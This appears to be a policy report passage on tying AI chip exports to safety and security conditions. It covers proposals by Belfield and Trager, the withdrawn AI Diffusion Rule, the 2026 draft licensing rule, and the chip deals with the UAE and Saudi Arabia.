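A conditional ban on chip exports is central to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material to countries that do not meet International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that an International AI Agency had not found compliant. The agency would grow out of existing AI safety institutes, and Belfield expects it to consist of American allies, without China.

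The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers document who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is answerable.
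3. Members require security features on the chips themselves, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the agency's regime.

Only the fourth phase is about safety regulation. The first three would strengthen existing export controls, and Belfield recommends them partly because they keep the fourth possible. The fourth targets what he calls a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated, much as a tax haven attracts money. He thinks the threat of losing access to chips would work because chips go out of date too fast for a haven to rely on a stockpile.

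*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes quotas for individual buyers, under rules set by a council that the G7, the OECD or the United Nations might convene. Quotas would let suppliers reduce a shipment without cutting a country off. Partners may find this smaller threat more credible because carrying it out would do the supplier less harm.

### Checks through cloud companies

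Suppliers can learn about a country's laws from a certificate, but somebody still has to watch what happens inside its data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes giving much of this work to the companies that own the computers. These companies would secure models against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers declare and, in some cases, refuse service to those who break the rules.

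This plan would regulate customers and does not include a bargain with allied governments, but it could easily be part of one. One of the licences that Trager and colleagues suggest would forbid data centres to serve unlicensed AI firms, and cloud companies could enforce that rule by closing those firms' accounts.

Heim and colleagues built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained very large models. The order did not explicitly give officials the power to stop a foreign customer's training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

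### A mid-sized ally orders 60,000 chips

Suppose the United States and other chip suppliers have combined Trager's certification with Belfield's chip ban, and a mid-sized ally wants the equivalent of 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a new data centre. According to Heim and colleagues, a customer needs about that many chips to carry out 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the size of training run that the Biden order singled out.

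The ally's parliament first has to pass a licensing law. Under the standards Trager and colleagues sketch, the law would cover large models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Their example threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, which the new data centre could reach in less than a day. They expected to adjust that figure over time, and it would clearly need adjusting here.

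The ally then needs people to enforce the law. It can build its own agency or ask the international organisation to inspect its firms, which is cheaper for a small country. Its own authorities would still impose any penalties. The organisation assesses both the law and its enforcement, and grants the certificate if both are good enough.

In the strong form, the ally must also ban AI products from uncertified countries. If China were uncertified, the ban would probably cover many products built on Chinese models. The ally would then have given up part of its most obvious fallback in exchange for American chips, and would depend on Washington more than before.

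Trager and colleagues expect the certificate to be necessary for receiving chips but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons. An ally has less incentive to pass a safety law if it expects Washington to hold up its chips over tariffs anyway.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts methods for checking chips after delivery by whether they check a chip's location, its user or its use. It considers methods that governments could introduce within about a year. The table adds the question that matters most for safety.

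| Question | Main evidence | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the chips still there? | Registry, random audits, signals that each chip must answer within a set time | Small diversions between audits |
| Who is using them? | The data centre's identity checks on customers and their owners | Front companies |
| Is anyone training a very large model? | Records of chips rented, hours of use and power consumption | A customer divides or disguises the work |
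| Has the developer tested the model for dangers? | The developer's report or the regulator's own tests | Ordinary cloud records do not show it |

For the third question, the provider can multiply the number of chips a customer rents by their rated speed, the hours of use and the share of capacity in use. It already has most of these figures for billing. Suppose a developer rents all 60,000 chips for 30 days and then moves the unfinished model to another provider. The first provider would record only a third of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers monitor the rate of use as well as the total, since 60,000 chips running together are suspicious even if the customer leaves early.

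The fourth question is much harder. Heim and colleagues say that a provider would have to see a customer's code and data to tell whether it ran a particular safety test, and providers promise not to look at these. Special hardware might one day let the customer prove that it ran the test without revealing anything else, but in 2024 these methods still needed work. Until they are ready, the supplier can check the ally's security commitments largely from records but must rely on the ally's regulator to check the safety commitments. An ally that only wanted the chips could pass a strong law and enforce it weakly. The certifying body would have to catch this by looking at results, as the Financial Action Task Force tries to do.

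If the ally lost its certificate, the chips it already had would normally keep running. The exception would be chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving an approval signal, which Belfield proposes as a defence against smuggling. An ally would surely notice that whoever controlled the signal could also use it in an ordinary trade dispute, and might refuse to build a national data centre on such chips.

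### The supplier's own commitments

Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI states have begun to regulate their own developers. That was reasonable in 2023, and Belfield could still assume it in September 2024, while Biden's executive order on AI was in force. Winter-Levy thought the incoming Trump administration was unlikely to use American compute to spread safety norms and might well use chips to win economic and diplomatic concessions. A government with those priorities has little reason to use its leverage for safety, as these proposals require.

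If the United States demanded rules that it did not apply to itself, it would have a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. Belfield admits that critics might find his agreement unfair for similar reasons. The treaty was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and it could do that while exempting those that already had it. But a safety agreement that exempted American companies would miss much of the danger, because they develop many of the most capable models.

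Trager and colleagues try to make equal rules more acceptable to leading states. Each state's own regulator would inspect its firms, so that foreign officials would not learn trade secrets, and the states with the most advanced AI industries might get reserved seats on the governing board. The inspection rule addresses an American worry about espionage, but neither measure addresses the objections of an administration that doesn't want to regulate its developers.

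### Other suppliers and substitutes

Belfield argues that his agreement needs only a few active members, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. All five have reasons to join, including concern about China and wanting to protect their own regulated companies from competitors in countries with looser rules. Trager and colleagues would borrow the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, which stops a buyer refused by one member from going to another.

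*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shared export controls seem hard to protect against a member that later breaks the agreement. The governments involved have also cooperated mainly against China, and asking them to refuse chips to a friendly country because its AI law is weak would be far more awkward politically.

Another objection is that these proposals would encourage smuggling. Belfield replies that the current controls already do, and that most assessments had found smuggling to be relatively small. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls depend on governments being able to detect diversion and check how buyers use chips after the sale, but provide no means of doing either.

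Allies might try to switch to another supplier, but Belfield argues that China is years if not decades from an independent supply of the best chips. That is a fairly good answer for countries that want to train frontier models, but many allies mainly want to run models trained elsewhere, which Winter-Levy points out may take fewer cutting-edge chips. If Washington refused to allow a local data centre, China might offer one. Heim and colleagues similarly warn that unless many countries adopt the same oversight of cloud computing, AI work could move to those that don't, and American providers could find it harder to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

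The bargaining also causes problems. Microsoft complained about the wait for licences while Washington negotiated over the company's partnership with G42, an Emirati technology firm. One industry source told Winter-Levy that country-by-country limits on chips would work as a "trustometer", showing every government how far Washington trusted it compared with its neighbours. Allies used to being treated as equals might resent being ranked more than they resent the limits.

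### Conditions in American chip rules

American officials have already put conditions on access to chips, but the conditions in three recent rules mostly concern security. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, it was meant to keep the most advanced American model weights under strict protection abroad and large chip clusters in places with a low risk of diversion. A BIS rule of January 2026 requires exporters to submit their customers' procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access and to describe the site's physical security (Mayer Brown, 2026). If the customer sells AI services, the exporter must also verify a commitment not to transfer model weights without disclosing it. The customer checks of November 2026 have the same purpose.

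Adding a safety condition might not require a new law. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule left intact its legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. It is much less certain that the US could use this legal basis to require an ally's developers to test their models, given WilmerHale's doubts about BIS's authority even over remote access to chips.

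## The AI Diffusion Rule and the domestic cost of export conditions

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for selling advanced AI chips to almost every country. A government outside a small group of favoured allies could get more chips for its companies by making commitments to the US government. BIS withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, so no ally had to decide whether the extra chips were worth the commitments. The episode is better evidence about the domestic cost of export conditions, because American companies and legislators had four months to fight over the rule.

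### Eighteen favoured allies

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then waived the requirement for some buyers and capped purchases by others. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, lists eighteen partners where companies could keep buying as many chips as they wanted: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. This group became known as the first tier. A buyer there only had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to transfer the chips to companies from outside the group without permission.

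Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were in the second tier, where each country had a cap, along with India, Singapore and most of the rest of the world. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27 were outside the first tier. BIS would normally refuse licences for the third tier, which consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts Cyprus, an EU member, in the third tier.

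Whether a company needed a licence depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it built its data centre. A company headquartered in Poland would still have needed a licence for a data centre in Germany.

BIS said it chose the first-tier governments because they had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies", and Gibson Dunn infers that Washington thought the second-tier governments had not yet done enough. But the regulation names the eighteen first-tier countries without giving a procedure for joining them, so a second-tier country such as Poland could find out how to raise its cap but not how to have it removed.

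### What Poland could have bought

The cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this at about 50,000 advanced chips. Every second-tier country had the same cap, so Poland could buy no more than Iceland. Because BIS counted performance, a country that bought newer and faster chips would reach its cap with fewer of them. BIS would normally refuse licences for exports above the cap.

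A government could as much as double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with Washington. The White House said the partner would align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

Some purchases did not count towards the cap. Each buyer could order about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. BIS could also approve a company as a "validated end user" with its own allowance outside the national cap (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Polish companies could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time. Only companies from the United States and the first tier could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world.

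The table gives the limits for Poland in chips equivalent to an Nvidia H100.

| Purchase | Without an arrangement | With an arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders | 1,700 a year for each buyer | The same |
| Licensed orders by all other buyers together, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| A Polish company with national status | Probably none | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
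| An American cloud company with universal status | Up to 7 per cent of its own AI compute worldwide | The same |

The "probably" is needed because the regulation is inconsistent. Its guidelines make a company eligible for national status only if its government has an arrangement with the U.S. government, but another passage merely allows American officials to ask for assurances before granting that status.

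Suppose a Polish company had wanted 60,000 H100s, about enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Without an arrangement, the order would have exceeded Poland's entire cap. An arrangement would have made room for it but left all other Polish buyers only 40,000 chips to share until the end of 2027. If the company had obtained national status, the order would not have counted toward the cap, and the company's own allowance would have covered it by the second quarter of 2025.

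Microsoft or Google could have built data centers in Poland that exceeded the country's basic cap. An American company that owned the equivalent of two million H100s could have installed 140,000 of them there, nearly three times the cap. The rule would therefore have limited how much compute Polish companies could own far more than how much they could rent, making Poland more reliant on American cloud companies.

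The arrangement would also have given Washington more information about Polish companies than about American ones. Companies with national status had to send BIS a list of their customers twice a year, while companies with universal status did not. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the Polish company's status and withdraw an American cloud company's permission to operate in Poland. Either step would have made leaving expensive for Poland once its data centres had been built around the arrangement.

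The leverage this gave the United States depended on a country's ambitions. Most second-tier countries were unlikely to want 50,000 chips by 2027, so losing the chance to buy more would not have hurt them. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) expected the rule mainly to affect the few countries that were able and eager to build major AI data centres. A NATO member in that position would probably have signed, since closer alignment on export controls would have been a fairly small concession.

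### No duty to test models

A company that wanted validated status had to accept a long list of conditions, all of them about security. It had to protect its data centres to the US government's standard for its own sensitive cloud systems, with no windows near the servers, and guards either on constant patrol or able to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes. It also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, vet its staff for links to the Chinese government and report its stock of chips every six months.

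The closest thing to a safety condition concerned human rights. Companies had to make sure nobody used their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. This would have limited what customers did with AI but would not have uncovered dangers in the models.

The rule also restricted where very large models could be trained. It controlled the weights of closed models (those with private weights) that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and were beyond the best open-weight model. No model met that description in January 2025. A company with validated status needed permission from BIS to train such a model in a second-tier country. The Polish buyer of 60,000 chips could therefore have had a data centre large enough to train a controlled model but no right to train one there. Someone who fears a race between many countries might count this as a gain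 for safety, but Poland would have contributed by staying out of frontier development, not by helping to make it safer.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the version published in the Federal Register, warns that advanced models could help people without expert knowledge design and produce chemical or biological weapons. The rule addressed this danger by controlling who held the models. It did not require developers to test models for these abilities, or governments to set up institutes that could. Its guidelines also exempted the intentional publication of model weights, so a validated company could have released an untested model publicly without violating the guidelines.

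The arrangements between governments might have gone further. The White House said they would build "shared values regarding the development, deployment, and use of AI", and a negotiator could have cited that phrase to ask for joint testing. But the three areas the White House listed did not include safety. The regulation's list of countries that had given assurances was empty when BIS issued the rule.

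### Objections from Europe

The European Commission responded the day the rule came out. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said they were concerned about the limits on some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk, and said they looked forward to discussing the matter with the next administration, which would take office a week later.

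The Commission had a particular reason to object because the rule divided the EU's single market. It let ten members buy chips without limit but capped the other seventeen, so a company's access would have depended on which member state it was headquartered in. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, objected publicly while his country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Swiss officials also raised the issue with Washington.

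The Europeans were trying to get the condition removed. It made sense for them to wait before offering anything in return, because exporters did not have to comply for four months and a new president might abolish the rule before then. In terms of the threat model, the probability of a cut-off was too low to justify even a small concession.

### Exporters and Congress

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hardest against the rule in Washington. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Nvidia published its objections, along with praise for the first Trump administration's AI policy, on the day BIS issued the rule.

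Nvidia would have lost sales wherever a cap took effect, while Oracle would have been restricted in where it could put its chips. An American cloud company with universal status had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and could place no more than a quarter outside the first tier, with no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. A company with 200,000 chips could therefore put only 14,000 in such a country, while a company with a million could put 70,000 there. This made the rule hardest on smaller providers that wanted one very large foreign site, and Oracle had just announced a major investment in Malaysia.

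The rule was less of a threat to the biggest cloud companies. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an article in a chip-industry newsletter, observed that validated status would mainly go to them, and the caps on local buyers would have sent them some business. Microsoft nevertheless asked the new administration in February 2025 to drop the quantity limits for second-tier allies, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, while keeping the security requirements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supported the rule in a *Wall Street Journal* article written with Matt Pottinger, a former Trump official.

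The exporters' best argument was that second-tier countries would buy from China instead. Biden's officials replied that China could not supply them. Huawei did not appear to have built a single data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling in foreign chips for use at home. That reply was good in January 2025 but weaker as a defence of caps that would last through 2027, by which time China might have had chips to export. It also did nothing for Nvidia's shareholders, because the caps would reduce Nvidia's sales whether or not Huawei replaced them.

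Republicans in Congress were divided. On 2 January 2025, the Republican-chaired House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the Biden administration to go ahead with the rule. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas attacked it, and in April seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw it. A new Republican administration would therefore have some support within its own party whether it kept the rule or dropped it.

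### Why the Trump administration withdrew the rule

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (13 May 2025), BIS justified the rescission by saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes another official complaint, that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Exporters had been saying most of this since January, so lobbying is the obvious explanation.

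But the same companies had made the same objections to Biden's officials, who issued the rule anyway. The lobbying succeeded only after the administration changed. Before that, it had at most softened the text. The Carnegie Endowment found the final requirements for model weights less burdensome than those in leaked drafts.

The change of administration does not explain everything either. On 30 January 2025, Gibson Dunn advised clients to prepare for the rule because it expected much of it, and the concerns about China behind it, to outlast Biden. Trump's officials also did not object to conditions as such, since a year later they drafted a rule that would have imposed more of them.

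Damage to alliances seems the least convincing of the official reasons. In April 2025, Trump had announced tariffs on nearly all of America's trading partners, including the allies in the second tier, so his administration was unlikely to give up export controls mainly to avoid offending countries like Poland or Switzerland. The caps did interfere with his diplomacy in the Gulf, where the chip deals he was pursuing would have been hard to fit under them. He was in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS announced the withdrawal.

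It is hard to judge whether the rule could have worked, because BIS never had to administer it. The Carnegie Endowment thought much of the reasoning behind it was sound, but warned of licensing delays unless BIS administered it competently. The rule was crude in giving Iceland and India the same cap and in treating NATO members like countries with a record of smuggling. BIS could have corrected these faults by adding countries to the first tier. Instead, it withdrew the whole rule and then needed 18 months to finish a replacement, so it evidently had no simpler design ready.

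The most plausible explanation is that exporters were now making their arguments to officials who cared more about chip sales and preferred to strike their own deals. Exporters had faced the same cost all along, but in May 2025 the government gave it more weight. An ally trying to predict whether Washington will carry out a threat therefore has to consider who is in office as well as how much American companies stand to lose.

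### A rule that nobody enforced

After May 2025, the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, but BIS declined to enforce it. That June, one trade adviser told a government advisory committee that she would still tell clients "to comply with the rules as they are published" (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear, Industry Officials Say*, 2025). Exporters therefore bore some of the cost of a condition that was gaining the government nothing.

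Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, whether the press release announcing the withdrawal counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, found that it did and that BIS had to submit it to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this finding applied to the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, while the planned repeal was not yet ready for review. Warren had the decision printed in the Senate record on 18 May. Congress could in principle have overturned the order by a joint resolution, but Trump could have vetoed it. BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

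### The draft licensing rule of 2026

The administration's first attempt to replace Biden's rule would have ended the unrestricted access to AI chips that the rule had given America's closest allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce officials had drafted a rule requiring companies to get permission for virtually all AI chip exports.

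The conditions would have become more demanding as orders grew:

- For up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the buyer would have faced a fairly simple review, with some exemptions.
- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give assurances to Washington, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World (2026).
- For more than 200,000 chips owned by one company in one country, the host government would have had to take part in the approval. The market-research firm TrendForce, relaying Bloomberg, says that Washington would have approved such exports only for allies that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure. The draft did not specify a ratio.

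The GB300 is much faster than the H100, so these thresholds were far higher than the caps in Biden's rule. Private companies could still reach them. TrendForce points out that Nscale, a British data-centre company, was planning to supply about 200,000 chips.

The reports differ on whether allies had to invest. Bloomberg reported that an ally had to offer both security commitments and investment. BusinessToday's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule on Global AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a Reuters report that described a choice between investing in American data centres and giving security guarantees. Either version would have been new because, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department Confirms Harsh New AI Export Rules*, Biden's rule never required a foreign government to invest in the United States. None of the reported terms concerned model testing.

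Wagner's argument would predict this pattern. Once the government had found a way to demand something from allies in exchange for chips, it asked for money and protection against rivals.

Commerce sent the draft to other agencies for comment in late February and withdrew it on 13 March, about a week after the press reports. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the government gave no reason on its website. An official said that the rule had only ever been a draft and that all the discussions were preliminary. BusinessToday cites unnamed analysts who suspected a split within the administration, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin.

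The timing would also fit pressure from exporters, since the draft would have required a licence for sales to their best foreign customers. But without a record of who objected, the withdrawal shows only that the administration was unwilling to adopt these conditions at that point, not whether the companies, the allies or other departments stopped them.

### Promoting exports instead

The administration had meanwhile begun to offer allies help with buying American AI. In Executive Order 14320, signed in July 2025, Trump told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data storage, cloud services, models, cybersecurity and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. If officials choose a package as a priority, the government can support it with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees. The department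 called the result a "menu of priority AI export packages" for allies and partners, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*.

At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, American officials said that a partner country's own leading AI companies could join the American packages. This answered a common complaint that buying American left no room for local industry. The officials also promised developing countries more help with financing. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI outright.

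The programme could in theory carry a safety condition. The Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, could give priority to packages for countries that take part in joint testing. This reward would be easier to sustain at home than a cap, because exporters would gain from it. But the order did not require any safety commitment from partner governments. Its purpose was to spread American technology and reduce reliance on rivals' systems, and a government that wants as many sales as possible has little reason to attach conditions to them.

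### Bills in Congress

The main chip bills of 2025 and early 2026 would have tightened security conditions, mostly against China. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling to China and other embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December after Nvidia campaigned against it.

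Other bills did better in the House of Representatives. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips rented through the cloud. The same month, its foreign affairs committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. Many Republicans were evidently willing to vote against Nvidia's interests when the buyer was Chinese.

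None of these bills would make an ally's chip supply depend on testing models or reporting incidents. The same exporters would oppose such a condition, and it would not have the support from fear of China that produced those majorities. Its supporters would have to persuade legislators to deny American chips to a British or Polish data centre because of a weak safety law, even though a foreign competitor would probably benefit.

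### The conditions that remain

The general rules no longer include the caps or the controls on model weights, and the investment requirement never got beyond a draft. The November 2026 rule treats Polish and German buyers the same. The main part of the AI Diffusion Rule that survives, in a new form, is the limit on renting compute to companies from China and other restricted countries. Some security and investment terms also remain in individual deals, especially in the Gulf.

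The remaining conditions cost American companies less than caps would have, and the cost falls on fewer of them. Nvidia loses orders from data centres that rent to Chinese companies or will not identify their customers. Cloud companies lose some Chinese customers abroad and must pay staff to check the rest. An exporter whose foreign buyers serve only local customers mostly has extra paperwork. The export programme shifts part of the cost to taxpayers, who bear the risk that a foreign buyer will not repay a loan the government has made or guaranteed.

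## Chips for security commitments in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia both made promises to Washington to get American AI chips, and the UAE's leading AI company agreed to remove its Chinese equipment. This is the strongest candidate for a case in which explicitly tying chips to security commitments worked. Neither country is a treaty ally of the United States. American companies needed a licence to sell advanced chips to either country, but not to Germany or Japan, so officials could withhold chips by not approving a sale.

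### G42 and Huawei

G42, a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi that builds data centres and AI models, used to work closely with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips. One American lawmaker called for sanctions on G42 over its alleged Chinese links, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE’s G42 in pivot from China*. In 2023, G42 reportedly reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department to scale back its presence in China.

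Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024. The Financial Times reported that the investment required negotiation with the Biden administration and that G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42*, 2024). Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said that because G42 was working so closely with Huawei, "we have an interest in changing that picture" (Silicon UK, *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*).

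Along with the demand, G42 got a replacement in Microsoft. G42 agreed to move its data platform to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). The chips went to Microsoft, which received licences from the Biden administration to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the UAE.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between the two companies, written in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers' identity. It also says it has built a compliance system based on industry auditing standards. Microsoft, which owns shares in G42, therefore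 does part of the checking itself.

### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited both countries in May 2025 and announced much larger deals. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the start of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. According to CNAS, the United States would also let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In return, the UAE committed to meet "robust US security standards" and to invest in American digital infrastructure.

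Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, and American and Saudi companies announced more than $80 billion of AI investments. In July 2025, CNAS noted that the security measures for Saudi Arabia and the UAE were still being developed. Washington announced the chips before it settled the conditions, which would have weakened its position, but it still controlled the licences.

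### Licences and deliveries

The first licences of Trump's second term went to Microsoft again. In September 2025, the Commerce Department let it ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s to the UAE. The actual number of chips is much smaller, because Microsoft is using Nvidia's far faster GB300s.

In November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent to each of two companies, G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. In later plans, Humain expects to fit about 6,000 chips of the same generation into 14 megawatts. At that rate, 35,000 would take up roughly 80 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 1-gigawatt centre in Abu Dhabi. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them.

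Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia had signed an AI partnership with the United States that same week and that the crown prince raised the investment pledge to $1 trillion. A memorandum on AI promised the kingdom access to American systems, with an assurance that adversaries could not use them. White House officials told the journalist Alexandra Kelley that no further details about the memorandum were available.

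The UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, in January 2026. The UAE and the United States had agreed to set up, within 30 days of their May 2025 framework, a working group to implement and monitor it. The group did not meet until March 2026, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). In May 2026, the Emirati ambassador in Washington confirmed that the UAE had received a first batch of Nvidia chips.

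Two months later, BIS gave the UAE a much better status. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the Emirati government, G42, G42's cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Other Emirati companies have to apply for approval, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS attributed the change to the UAE's support in the war against Iran and its efforts to keep technology from leaking. The UAE also reaffirmed a commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres.

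Saudi Arabia still needs American approvals. In October 2026, Humain announced plans for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips and 84 megawatts of capacity, but 70 of those megawatts depend on final agreements (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

### How Washington checks

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and says it monitors whether G42 and Humain meet their conditions. Licences for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE also barred entry to staff from embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025).

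G42 is testing a more ambitious method called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a system that uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and shows American officials in real time who is using the chips. If it works, Washington would learn much more than from an occasional audit. But G42 runs the pilot voluntarily, so it could presumably stop without breaking a licence condition. Like the customer checks in the November 2026 rule, the system is a security measure and would not show whether a model was dangerous.

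### Safety in the published terms

The published terms come closest to safety cooperation in the 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, but even that names no test.

| Agreement | Closest public wording or content | What it would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, 2024 | "world-leading standards in AI safety and security" | Two companies follow standards that the announcement does not name |
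| US–UAE framework, 2025 | "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" | No specific task |
| Chip approvals for G42 and Humain, 2025 | "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | Security measures and reports on unstated matters |
| US–Saudi partnership, 2025 | Joint research, alongside chips and data centres | Research on unstated subjects |
| BIS rule for the UAE, 2026 | None | Nothing |

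The first row's wording comes from the companies' announcement, as UAE Preferred reproduced it. The outline of the Saudi partnership comes from ARY News' *Saudi Arabia gets access to advanced US AI technology* (2025). Unpublished licence conditions could contain more, but governments usually like to advertise safety work, and a joint testing programme would have been easy to announce.

G42 helped develop a model that could have been tested, the large Arabic language model Jais, which Microsoft offers to its cloud customers. In February 2025, G42, Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi university founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which researches and promotes standards for responsible AI. This may be useful safety work, but nothing suggests that Washington made it a condition of supplying chips.

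### Why these demands succeeded

Officials can inspect a data centre for Huawei equipment and ask for a list of its customers, and both sides know what would count as complying. A demand to test models properly is much harder to settle, because the two sides would first have to agree which dangers matter and how much testing is enough. The American government would also need enough specialists to judge the results.

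The demand also gave American companies more business. Microsoft gained a large cloud customer when G42 dropped Huawei. Nvidia had fought the AI Diffusion Rule because its caps threatened sales, but some in the industry support a condition that replaces a Chinese supplier with an American one. A testing requirement would delay sales without bringing in customers.

The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about how many chips to send to the Gulf, but both wanted to keep the chips away from China. In the threat model, V (the value of the partner's compliance) was therefore high under both presidents, and the partner could expect the security condition to survive an election. An Emirati official had no similar reason to expect a safety condition to last, since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office.

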